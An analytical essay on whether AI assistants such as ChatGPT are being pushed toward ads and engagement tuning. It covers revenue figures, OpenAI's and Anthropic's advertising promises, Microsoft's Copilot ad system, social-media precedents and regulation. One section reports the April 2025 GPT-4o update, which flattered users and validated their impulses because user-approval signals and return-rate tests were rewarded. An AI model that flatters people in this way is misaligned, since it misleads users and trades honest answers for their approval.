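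The September figure conflicts with an earlier press report of nearly $70 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a blog's repost of a financial commentary, attributes the gap to revenue that belonged to OpenAI's partners. The blog is a weak source, but OpenAI's reported quarterly revenue supports the lower figure. Brockman said that the run rate grew 70% during the third quarter. If it rose steadily from about $29 billion to $50 billion, revenue for the quarter would be about $9.7 billion, compared with about $13.6 billion if it ended at $70 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* gives actual revenue of $10 billion for the quarter.

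User growth had slowed as well. In February Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. But between that month and early December, weekly users rose from just over 900 million to 1.2 billion, an average of about 3% a month.

None of this shows that the market for assistants has matured. Anthropic's revenue was still rising by almost half in a single quarter, and OpenAI's sales had surged in September when people liked GPT-6. OpenAI had also slowed once before, in the spring, when its run rate of around $25 billion implied growth of only 19% for the year. Semafor's *Why OpenAI’s slowdown isn’t as bad as it looks* argued that this slowdown didn't matter, because attracting users was more important than making sales. The autumn stall is therefore better evidence of what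 one company does when it falls behind its own plans than of what every company will do once nearly everyone who wants an assistant has one.

### The memo of 3 December

OpenAI's management no longer agrees that users matter more than sales. On the day the Journal published its report, Greg Brockman told staff in a memo that the company's main measure would be "time-discounted revenue" instead of weekly users, and that they should plan around six months rather than two years. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the memo.

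Discounting means counting a dollar for less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 that arrives in two years counts as $83 today (100 ÷ 1.1²). At 50% a year, it counts as $44. At the lower rate, a student who uses ChatGPT free now and subscribes after graduating is still worth a lot. At the higher rate, an extra ad this month looks better. Press accounts of the memo give no rate, so the new measure doesn't by itself imply that OpenAI should try to get more money from its free users now. The instruction to plan only six months ahead does suggest that, although Brockman made exceptions for long-term projects such as drug development.

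In a passage quoted by Mint, Brockman wrote that if the same spending would attract more users in one region but more expected revenue in another, "all else equal we should favor the second." He also expected OpenAI to build some features for paying customers before offering them to everyone. The free plan would stay, with ads helping to pay for it. People in poorer countries have the most to lose from favoring revenue over user growth, because advertisers pay little there and few users can afford a subscription.

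OpenAI also responded to the stall by offering subscribers more. It extended its dots agents, previously a $100 feature, to the $20 plan, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. The broadcasting and switching-cost models both predict something like this, because a company losing ground to a close rival has to offer better terms to the customers who could leave.

### Facebook and ChatGPT at the same age

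ChatGPT turned four on 30 November 2026. Facebook turned four in February 2008, so its results for 2007 are the nearest match by age. The last column shows Facebook in 2011, when its audience was closer in size to ChatGPT's.

| | Facebook, 2007 | ChatGPT, 2026 | Facebook, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at the end of the year | Almost 4 | 4 | Almost 8 |
| Users | Over 50 million a month | 1.2 billion a week | 845 million a month |
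| Revenue | $153 million | About $35 billion, for all of OpenAI | $3.7 billion |
| Advertising's share | Nearly all, if similar to the 98% of 2009 | 2% to 3% | 85% |
| Revenue per average user | $4 to $5 | About $35 | $5.11 |

Facebook announced its early user counts at the time, 12 million at the end of 2006 and 50 million in October 2007, and the 2007 revenue per user is a rough estimate based on them. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI has told investors to expect the $35 billion, and that figure is consistent with its reported quarterly revenue. The figure includes sales to businesses, many of which never use ChatGPT itself. If only half came from individuals, ChatGPT would still earn more than $17 per user, over three times what Facebook earned at either age.

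ChatGPT's ads will bring in less than $1 per user in 2026, while Facebook at the same age probably earned more than $4, even before adjusting for inflation. Facebook sold ads from its first year, but ChatGPT had none for more than three years, so Facebook is not a precedent for a product that starts selling ads that late.

OpenAI needs much more money from each user than Facebook ever did. Facebook lost 81 cents for every dollar of revenue in 2007 but made a profit two years later. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in its latest quarter, on an adjusted basis. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 alone and has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If subscriptions and business sales can't bring in enough money, ads are the obvious alternative.

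### Evidence that OpenAI has tuned ChatGPT for engagement

The growth of ads is little evidence of whether OpenAI has tried to make people use ChatGPT more. Dave Dugan, who runs its global ad sales and used to work at Meta, said that people are "not coming to ChatGPT to scroll", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* (2026). His remark describes why people open the app, not whether the company wants them to open it more often. Most of the evidence on that question comes from before the ads.

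Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later ran the product, told the reporters that some researchers at the time did not see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company. In October 2025, Turley declared a "code orange" and circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages confirmed the announcement.

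The Decoder also relays a claim from The Information that OpenAI was prioritizing engagement metrics when it tuned its finished models for conversation. It links this to the way ChatGPT often ends an answer by suggesting several follow-up questions. About one in five OpenAI employees had come from Meta, and an internal task force asked staff whether the company was becoming too much like Meta. This evidence is weaker than the memo because the sources are anonymous, a suggested question can be useful, and hiring people from Meta doesn't show what they were told to do.

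### The flattering update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows how such measures can change a model. With the update, GPT-4o flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During the last stage of training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the response is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

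An invented example shows how little it can take to favor flattery, even if nobody intends to. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up two-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The preference flips once user ratings make up more than a third of the score.

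Training was only part of the problem. Before releasing the update, OpenAI also had a small number of users try several candidate versions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, but managers released it anyway. OpenAI gives much the same account of the decision, admitting that it put the positive test results ahead of its testers' doubts and that this was "the wrong call". It says only that the results showed users liked the model, and doesn't mention daily return rates.

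The thumbs-up signal rewards approval rather than time spent, so the episode doesn't prove that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to hold attention. The release decision is more revealing, because a company that keeps choosing whichever version brings the most people back will end up with a product tuned for return visits, even if it never uses return visits in training. OpenAI defends return rates on the grounds that people come back to what is useful, but in this case they came back to a version that its most vocal users called absurd within a day or two. In its first explanation, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

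OpenAI's later conduct is mixed. It went back to a March version that was also too flattering, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. In August 2025 it replaced this with the less validating GPT-5 and added reminders to take a break. A company that cared only about engagement would hardly have made these changes. Then Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and OpenAI let people choose friendlier personalities. When it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, some attached users protested, but Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still used the model daily, so OpenAI gave up little by ignoring them.

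There is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI set targets for daily use and let return rates influence what it released, all before ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point to pressure from investors and competitors, while OpenAI says that people who find ChatGPT useful will subscribe. The evidence suggests that subscriptions and high generation costs aren't enough to stop a company from pursuing engagement, and that a company can pursue it before it has ads.

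Ads could still strengthen ChatGPT's habit of suggesting follow-ups. A fair check would be to ask the same questions on Free and Go, which carry ads, and on Plus, which doesn't. More follow-up suggestions on Free and Go would be evidence that advertising had changed the product.

### Ads in other assistants

Other companies' choices show whether OpenAI is typical. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* surveys official documents as of May 2026. The table starts from that survey and adds later evidence for ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude.

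| Product | Paid ads | Other commercial features | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, on Free and Go | Trial of agents sponsored by businesses | October 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below answers, with a line linking the ad to the conversation | Checkout inside Copilot | 2026 |
| Google AI Overviews | Above and below the AI answer, and inside it in some countries | Shopping in Google's AI Mode | May 2026 |
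| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed | Shopping mode, and chats may shape ads on Meta's other apps | May 2026 |
| Perplexity | None; sellers can't pay to appear among related products | Purchases inside Perplexity | May 2026 |
| Claude | None | No unsolicited product placements | October 2026 |

Google and Meta both have mature ad businesses, but they have behaved differently. Google puts ads around the AI answers in its search engine, but as of May it had no documented ads in the Gemini app. Meta, which depends on advertising, hadn't disclosed any paid placement inside Meta AI, but it can profit from conversations there by using them to target ads elsewhere. For example, someone might tell Meta AI about a hiking trip and then see ads for boots on Instagram. A count of ads inside assistants would miss this practice, which gives Meta a stronger reason to encourage personal conversation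 than OpenAI's ads yet give OpenAI.

Perplexity, by contrast, appears to have moved away from ads. It began selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024, but in February 2026 the Financial Times reported that it was phasing ads out because executives feared they would make people doubt the answers. This shows that an assistant company can reverse course, but Perplexity is small. Its share of web visits to assistants had fallen below 1% by September 2026, and a company with few visitors loses little revenue by dropping ads.

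OpenAI abandoned Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT, about six months after launching it in September 2025. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks* reports that few people adopted it and transactions ran into problems. The feature failed commercially, so its removal is not evidence of restraint.

### Microsoft's Copilot experiment

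The clearest measurement of a company increasing its ads comes from Microsoft. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a new ad system for Copilot. In a 20-day test on the live product, revenue per thousand rose 22% and ad coverage rose 74%.

The system first uses one model to decide whether any ad belongs in the conversation. If so, a second model predicts what the person might want to buy, searches the available ads and selects three. In one example, someone asks which shade of concealer suits them. The first model rules out an ad because the person wants advice and hasn't asked where to buy anything.

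Microsoft trained the first model to be cautious about showing ads. The model gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for missing a suitable moment, and loses 2 for showing an ad at an unsuitable one. If p is the chance that the moment is suitable, showing an ad earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, and holding back earns (1 − p) − p. Showing the ad is better only when p is above 0.6. If the model lost 1 point for either mistake, the threshold would be 0.5. So the rule protects users a little, and Microsoft could weaken or strengthen that protection by changing the 2-point penalty.

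Although the system was cautious about each ad, it showed ads in 74% more answers, and revenue per thousand rose 22%. If "revenue per thousand" means per thousand answers, as is usual in search advertising, the average answer with ads earned 30% less than before (1.22 ÷ 1.74 ≈ 0.70), apparently because the system had found many more moments that were suitable for ads but less valuable. If it means per thousand ads, revenue more than doubled.

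Zuo and colleagues give only relative changes, so coverage could have risen from 5% to about 9% or from 40% to about 70%. They also don't report whether people kept using Copilot as much, and 20 days would be too short to show a slow loss of users. The experiment is good evidence that better technology can raise ad coverage without the market maturing. It doesn't show tuning for engagement, because the system chooses ads for a conversation without altering the answers and isn't designed to prolong it.

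### Slower growth or a stock listing

Several of OpenAI's actions fit the transitional argument. It dropped its chief executive's opposition to ads, spread them to 89 countries within nine months and then ranked revenue above users. It also wants to make leaving harder, at least for businesses. In a memo described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*, its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff that deeper integration "raises switching costs" and that selling customers several products would make OpenAI harder to replace. Doctorow says companies do something close to this before they start treating customers worse.

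The timing fits less well, because OpenAI introduced ads while ChatGPT was growing quickly and had set targets for daily use even earlier. It had delayed the ads because of a scare about competition. It also closed Sora, its most feed-like product, which cost an estimated $15 million a day to run. It moved its efforts towards programmers and businesses. Individuals supplied about 60% of its revenue in March, but businesses supplied more than half by the autumn. OpenAI was moving away from Facebook's business model, although it had started using ads, as Facebook does, to make money from people who don't pay.

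Ads supplied 4% of OpenAI's revenue in late 2026, but the company's forecasts suggest that this share could grow. Income Magazine's *Sam Altman anunţă creşterea ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI expected ads to supply less than half of its future revenue. The company was forecasting total revenue of $280 billion in 2030, so its ad target of $100 billion would be about 36%. That is below half, but about nine times the late-2026 share.

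Brockman attributed the memo to the stock listing that OpenAI plans for 2027. He told staff that a public company would face more scrutiny of its business figures. A company can face such pressure while its market is still growing fast. Facebook, for example, put its first ads on phones two months before it sold shares in 2012. But a listing doesn't force a company to sell ads. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a share sale in November 2026 and had no ads in Claude, though it has been public for only a few weeks. Google has been public since 2004 and kept ads out of the Gemini app until at least May.

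OpenAI's need for cash may matter more than maturity or the listing. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to last just under three years at the 2026 rate of spending, and it was struggling to complete a new funding round. Anthropic was close to covering its costs, so it could forgo advertising revenue much more easily.

These explanations predict different things for 2027. If maturity is the cause, ads should spread across all the large assistants as they run out of new users, regardless of each company's finances. If going public is the cause, Anthropic should begin to soften its position on ads as its shareholders ask for growth. If the need for cash is the cause, OpenAI should increase its ads fastest when its other sales fall short, and ease off if those sales recover.

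## Judging promises and laws that limit advertising

A company that needs cash may still limit advertising if it has promised to or if the law requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published promises about advertising, and governments have begun to regulate chatbots. These limits matter only if they still hold when a company would gain from dropping them.

To judge a promise before that point, it helps to ask who can change it, what breaking it would cost, and whether an outsider could detect a breach. Detection matters because a company bears the cost of a secret breach only if someone discovers it. Suppose a breach would earn $200 million and its discovery would cost $1 billion in lost customers. If outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of discovering it, the expected cost is $100 million and the breach is profitable. An even chance raises the expected cost to $500 million, which is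 more than the breach would earn.

### OpenAI's advertising principles

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles about three weeks before the first ads appeared in ChatGPT. Four of them contain promises. The other, that advertising supports the company's mission by making AI more accessible, does not limit advertising.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they can't see |
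|---|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | Whether answers favour advertisers | Small biases, or biases present on every plan |
| Chats stay private from advertisers | What advertisers receive in their reports | How OpenAI itself uses chats to choose ads |
| Users control their data and can avoid ads | Whether the settings and an ad-free plan exist | Whether deleted data is really gone |
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent | Very little | Internal targets, training signals and release tests |

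Outsiders could test whether ads influence answers by asking the same shopping questions on free accounts with ads on and with ads off. Suppose a hotel chain appeared in 20% of answers without ads and 30% with them. A test with about 300 answers from each group would detect the difference four times out of five. If ads raised the figure only to 22%, the same detection rate would require about 6,500 answers per group. Evertune's study of ad coverage used more than 400,000 prompts, so a test of this size is practical. The test would miss a model that favoured sponsors on every account, but researchers could look for that by checking whether a brand gets more mentions after it starts advertising.

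The privacy promise limits what OpenAI shares with advertisers, but OpenAI can still use conversations to choose ads. During the test, it used the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to ads, while advertisers received only totals such as views and clicks. But if a removals firm's ads appear only beside conversations about moving house, the firm can guess what people who click on them have been discussing. OpenAI says it has guardrails against narrow targeting.

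OpenAI promised to always offer a way to avoid ads, "including a paid tier that's ad-free." This requires only one ad-free paid tier, so OpenAI could put ads on Plus without breaking the promise, as long as Pro stayed ad-free. The subscription fees that Plus users pay protect them better than the promise does.

The promise not to optimise for time spent is the most relevant to whether ChatGPT will come to resemble a feed, but it is also the weakest. It doesn't cover how often people return. Three months before OpenAI published it, the head of ChatGPT set a goal of raising daily users by 5%. The company could pursue that goal without violating the wording of its promise.

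OpenAI has also repeated this promise less consistently than the others. When it began testing ads in February, it restated the principles, but the paragraph headed "Long-term value" described how ads help people discover products. OpenAI left out time spent and the earlier statement that trust and user experience come before revenue. Its closing list of things that "will always remain true" covers independent answers, private conversations and user control. The omission doesn't withdraw the January promise, but it makes it harder for critics to hold the company to it. In December, OpenAI made revenue its main measure of success.

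The rules about which subjects can carry ads have changed more clearly. In January, OpenAI said that during the test it would keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, rule out ads when a user, relative or close friend has a sensitive health condition, but not necessarily when a sensitive subject comes up in passing. OpenAI now also accepts some American ads for dental services, dietary supplements, health insurance, credit cards and personal loans, if it approves the advertiser. OpenAI didn't break its word, since the January rule applied only to the test. But within ten months it had loosened a limit that looked firm, and it didn't need anyone's agreement to do so.

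The same policies bar ads from conversations that show loneliness, grief or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. If OpenAI recognises such a conversation, it gains no direct ad revenue by prolonging it. OpenAI's own software decides which conversations qualify in most cases, with some human review.

OpenAI can change any of its promises about advertising without anyone else's agreement. Breaking them could bring legal trouble and drive away subscribers, who currently supply far more revenue than advertisers do. The risk of losing subscribers will be a weaker deterrent if ad revenue grows as planned. OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it published no figures that would let outsiders check this.

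### Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of ads

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* makes a broader promise that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and Claude will not include product placements that users did not ask for. Anthropic argues that even separate, labelled ads would give it a reason to get people to use Claude for longer and return more often. The argument also served Anthropic commercially, since its main rival was about to introduce ads.

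An outsider could detect a sponsored link immediately. Paid influence inside an answer would be as hard to find in Claude as in ChatGPT.

The pledge allows shopping features. Anthropic plans features that let people find, compare and buy products, and it is interested in having Claude handle whole purchases. It says the user, not an advertiser, must start any such interaction. That rule doesn't cover whether shops may pay Anthropic. If shops paid commissions and Claude favoured the one that paid most, that would breach the spirit of the pledge, and probably its ban on influence by advertisers. But Anthropic could argue that a shop paying for a completed sale isn't an advertiser. It could close this gap by promising to take no commissions, or the same commission from every seller.

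Anthropic hasn't promised to keep its approach forever either. It says it will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit the approach, so users should hear about a change, but the promise doesn't give them a say in it.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus is consistent with the pledge. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the filing contains no ad tier or sponsored answers. Digiday quotes a Statement in the filing that Anthropic has "chosen not to introduce that pressure into Claude." Companies are liable for misleading investors, so this statement carries more weight than a blog post. However, it doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep making that choice.

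### Who could change Anthropic's mind

Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to sell ads, because two special kinds of stock described in the Anthropic prospectus keep control from them. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees and is meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

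The other belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder's own shares carry another 1.6%, which gives the founders a combined total of about 61%. They could therefore outvote public investors on any advertising question, even if all the public investors voted together.

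NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and has to work through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the pledge depends more on the founders than on the trustees.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and doesn't mention advertising. Its directors could decide that ads serve this purpose by paying for safety research or wider access. OpenAI's for-profit company has the same legal form, and a non-profit foundation controls it, yet it sells ads and says they serve its mission. Users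 can't enforce the public purpose in court, since Delaware law reserves that right for shareholders with large enough holdings.

This structure protects directors who want to keep the pledge but doesn't force the others to keep it. Investors could still apply pressure by selling their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in stock. The founders also own a good deal of stock. Their control will eventually end. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of them have left and their special stock is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace the whole board in a single election.

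KSL also reports that Anthropic's lead independent director is Reed Hastings, who was running Netflix when it dropped its opposition to ads. Snap also changed its mind, selling its first ad in 2014 after three years without any, according to Digiday. Both companies reversed themselves without breaking any binding obligation, though neither case shows that Anthropic will do the same.

### Facebook's user votes

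In 2009, Facebook promised its users a vote on any policy change that attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company if at least 30% of active users took part.

In late 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish user votes on policy changes, and put the proposal itself to a vote. About 668,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the new policies. But the result was binding only if 30% of Facebook's roughly one billion users voted, or about 300 million people. Facebook treated the vote as advisory and ended the system.

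The threshold made Facebook's promise almost worthless, so Facebook never had to break it. Few people will read a long policy document and vote on it, especially when their vote is very unlikely to count. A company that wanted to give users real power could let them elect a few representatives or ask a random sample of users to decide.

The privacy promises failed in another way. DT Next's reprint of Hitzig's essay cites the FTC's claim that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control in fact made private information public. The FTC made this allegation in a 2011 complaint, which Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. The complaint concerned changes in December 2009 that exposed information such as friend lists, even for people who had chosen to hide them.

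The FTC also alleged that Facebook had let some advertisers learn who clicked on their ads, despite promising not to share personal information with advertisers. Outsiders could discover this because users' browsers sent the identifying information to the advertisers' sites. Discovering what Facebook did with the same data on its own computers would have been much harder.

The settlement turned Facebook's privacy promises into a 20-year legal order with an outside assessment every two years. But in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, to settle claims that it had violated the order. The accounting firm PwC had approved Facebook's privacy controls in an assessment covering 2015 to 2017, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. An audit helps only if the auditor examines the relevant practices and has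 reason to report what it finds.

### How WhatsApp stayed free of ads until 2025

WhatsApp is the most encouraging precedent for Anthropic. Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded the messaging service in 2009 and opposed advertising from early on. For several years it charged some users about a dollar a year. When Facebook announced in February 2014 that it would buy WhatsApp for $19 billion, Koum assured users that no ads would interrupt their communication.

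Ads arrived in June 2025, more than eleven years later. No single cause explains such a long delay.

- **The founders' contracts.** Acton told Forbes in 2018 that he and Koum could claim all their remaining shares early if Facebook introduced ways of making money from WhatsApp without their consent. Acton left in 2017 after disagreements that included advertising, and gave up shares worth about $850 million because Facebook disputed that the clause applied. Koum left in 2018.
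- **Encryption.** Since 2016 WhatsApp has encrypted messages so that the company can't read them. It therefore couldn't use their contents to choose ads.
- **Other income.** Facebook and Instagram made enough money for their owner to wait. WhatsApp also began charging businesses to message customers, and the owner sold ads on its other apps that opened a WhatsApp chat.
- **Fear of losing users.** In early 2021, a confusing new privacy policy sent millions of people to rival apps, and WhatsApp postponed it.

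The contracts can't be the whole explanation. Facebook lost its strongest internal opponents of ads when the founders left, and it announced plans for ads soon afterward, but it shelved those plans in 2020. The remaining obstacles were commercial, and they delayed the ads for another five years.

The founders' promise also affected where the ads went. The ads appear in a separate tab for public channels and for updates that vanish after a day, not in people's chats. Meta says it chooses them using limited information, such as a person's city and language, and doesn't use the contents of messages. So Koum's assurance has held in a narrow sense, though a user in 2014 would probably have taken it to mean no ads at all.

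WhatsApp had strong network effects, an owner that depended on advertising and more than two billion users by 2020. If a promise and other income could delay ads for that long under those conditions, they could also keep ads out of Claude for years. But Claude reads everything people type, so it lacks the technical barrier that WhatsApp's encryption provides. WhatsApp also had a rich parent company, whereas Anthropic has to pay for its own computing.

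### American law

As of December 2026, American rules on ads in chatbots come mainly from older consumer protection law. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, so a company that breaks a published promise or disguises an ad can face an enforcement case. In 2023 the FTC's staff advised companies that people should know when an AI product is steering them towards a seller because of a commercial relationship. That advice isn't binding, and the FTC has to discover a violation of the Act before it can bring a case.

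This gives some legal force to OpenAI's promise about answers, but less to its promise about time spent, because OpenAI could define "optimize" narrowly. A company can also announce a new policy for the future, though the FTC has long objected to companies applying weaker privacy terms to data they have already collected.

State laws on companion chatbots regulate safety more than how operators make money. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires similar precautions, including break reminders for users the operator knows are minors, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. An early draft of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable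 rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision before passing it.

Neither law bans advertising to lonely people or tuning a companion to bring users back. A reminder every three hours is a modest limit for an app like Chai, whose users averaged 72 minutes a day.

Federal children's privacy law requires online services to get parental consent before collecting personal data from anyone under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows the user's age. This requirement does not cover teenagers. OpenAI's own policy is to show no ads to users it believes are under 18.

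### European law

European Union consumer law prohibits undisclosed paid content and undisclosed payment for a higher ranking in search results. These rules apply to companies in general, so a company whose chatbot secretly favoured sponsors would probably break them.

The EU's AI Act has required chatbots since August 2026 to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025 it has also banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Persuading someone to buy a different novel is very unlikely to meet that standard. Under the act's preamble, common, lawful advertising practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

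The Digital Services Act has stricter advertising rules, which bar online platforms from profiling minors to target ads at them and from using sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target ads at anyone. But the act defines a platform as a service that stores what users provide and spreads it to the public, which describes Facebook much better than a private conversation with an assistant. If ChatGPT's search feature were designated a very large search engine, OpenAI would have to undergo yearly independent audits and keep a public archive of ads, which would make some breaches easier to detect. The two bans still would not apply, because they cover only platforms.

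Europe's general privacy law covers AI assistants however they are classified, and it normally requires explicit consent to use health data for advertising. The law has already affected companies. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI to choose ads, but not in the EU. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million in 2025, partly for failing to check users' ages.

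### Comparison with the rules for early social media

Facebook faced much less regulation when it was as old as ChatGPT is now. In 2008, American law protected children under 13 and banned deception, as it does now, but no state had a law about how feeds affected minors. Utah passed one of the first in 2023, when Facebook was 19. New York's law on AI companions took effect within three years of ChatGPT's launch.

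Companies also have less legal protection when their products write the answers. Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has shielded American websites from most claims over what their users post, but an assistant's maker can't easily blame a user for what the assistant wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge let a mother whose son had died proceed with product liability claims against Character.AI, and the company later agreed to settle.

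These differences count against the transitional argument, since Facebook changed under weaker rules than assistants face now. But most of the new rules concern disclosure and physical safety. None of them stops a company from showing more labelled ads or setting a target for daily users.

### Hitzig's three proposals

Hitzig wants rules that would keep AI widely available without encouraging companies to manipulate users. Her first proposal, in DT Next's reprint, is a surcharge on businesses that use AI for work people once did, to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. She compares it to the fees American phone companies pay to support service in rural areas and for poor households.

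Replacing ChatGPT's ad revenue by charging businesses more would cost them little today. In November, the ads were bringing in $2 billion a year and OpenAI's business customers at least $25 billion, so an 8% surcharge on those customers would be enough. The cost would be far higher if OpenAI met its forecasts for 2030, which are $100 billion from ads and $180 billion from everything else. If businesses supplied half of that $180 billion, replacing the ad revenue would more than double their bills.

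A company that added the surcharge alone would also lose customers to rivals, so governments would have to impose it on the whole industry. The surcharge could also climb, as the American phone fund's did. That charge had risen above 35% of the relevant revenue by 2025 because that revenue had shrunk. A company could also collect the subsidy and still sell ads unless the law made it choose between the two.

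Her second proposal is to accept ads but put them under an independent board that includes experts and user representatives. The board would have binding authority over which conversations companies may use for targeting, which policy changes count as significant and what companies tell users. This addresses the main weakness of OpenAI's principles, that OpenAI alone can change them.

Hitzig's precedents are only partly encouraging. Workers hold up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large German companies, but in most of these companies shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Meta must obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its broader recommendations. A board for assistants would also need wider powers than Hitzig lists. Without access to training signals, release tests and usage targets, it could protect people's data and still miss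 that the company was tuning its assistant to bring them back every day.

Third, she proposes placing users' data with a trust or cooperative that has a legal duty to act for them. She cites MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members store their health data and decide which researchers may use it.

A trust suits research better than conversation, because a researcher can wait for permission but an assistant has to read a question to answer it. A trust could still control what happens to the chat afterwards, such as whether a company may keep it, train on it or use it to target ads. It could also make switching assistants easier by holding people's histories outside any one company, which goes further than their current portability rights. But an ad that matches only the current question needs no stored history, so a trust would leave much of ChatGPT's ad business unaffected.

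Of the three, binding oversight would do most to make existing promises credible, because overseers could stop a company from rewriting its promises and inspect it for breaches. A surcharge would reduce the need for ads but would not reveal how a company trains its assistant. A trust would protect what people have already told an assistant, but the assistant could still flatter them in later answers.
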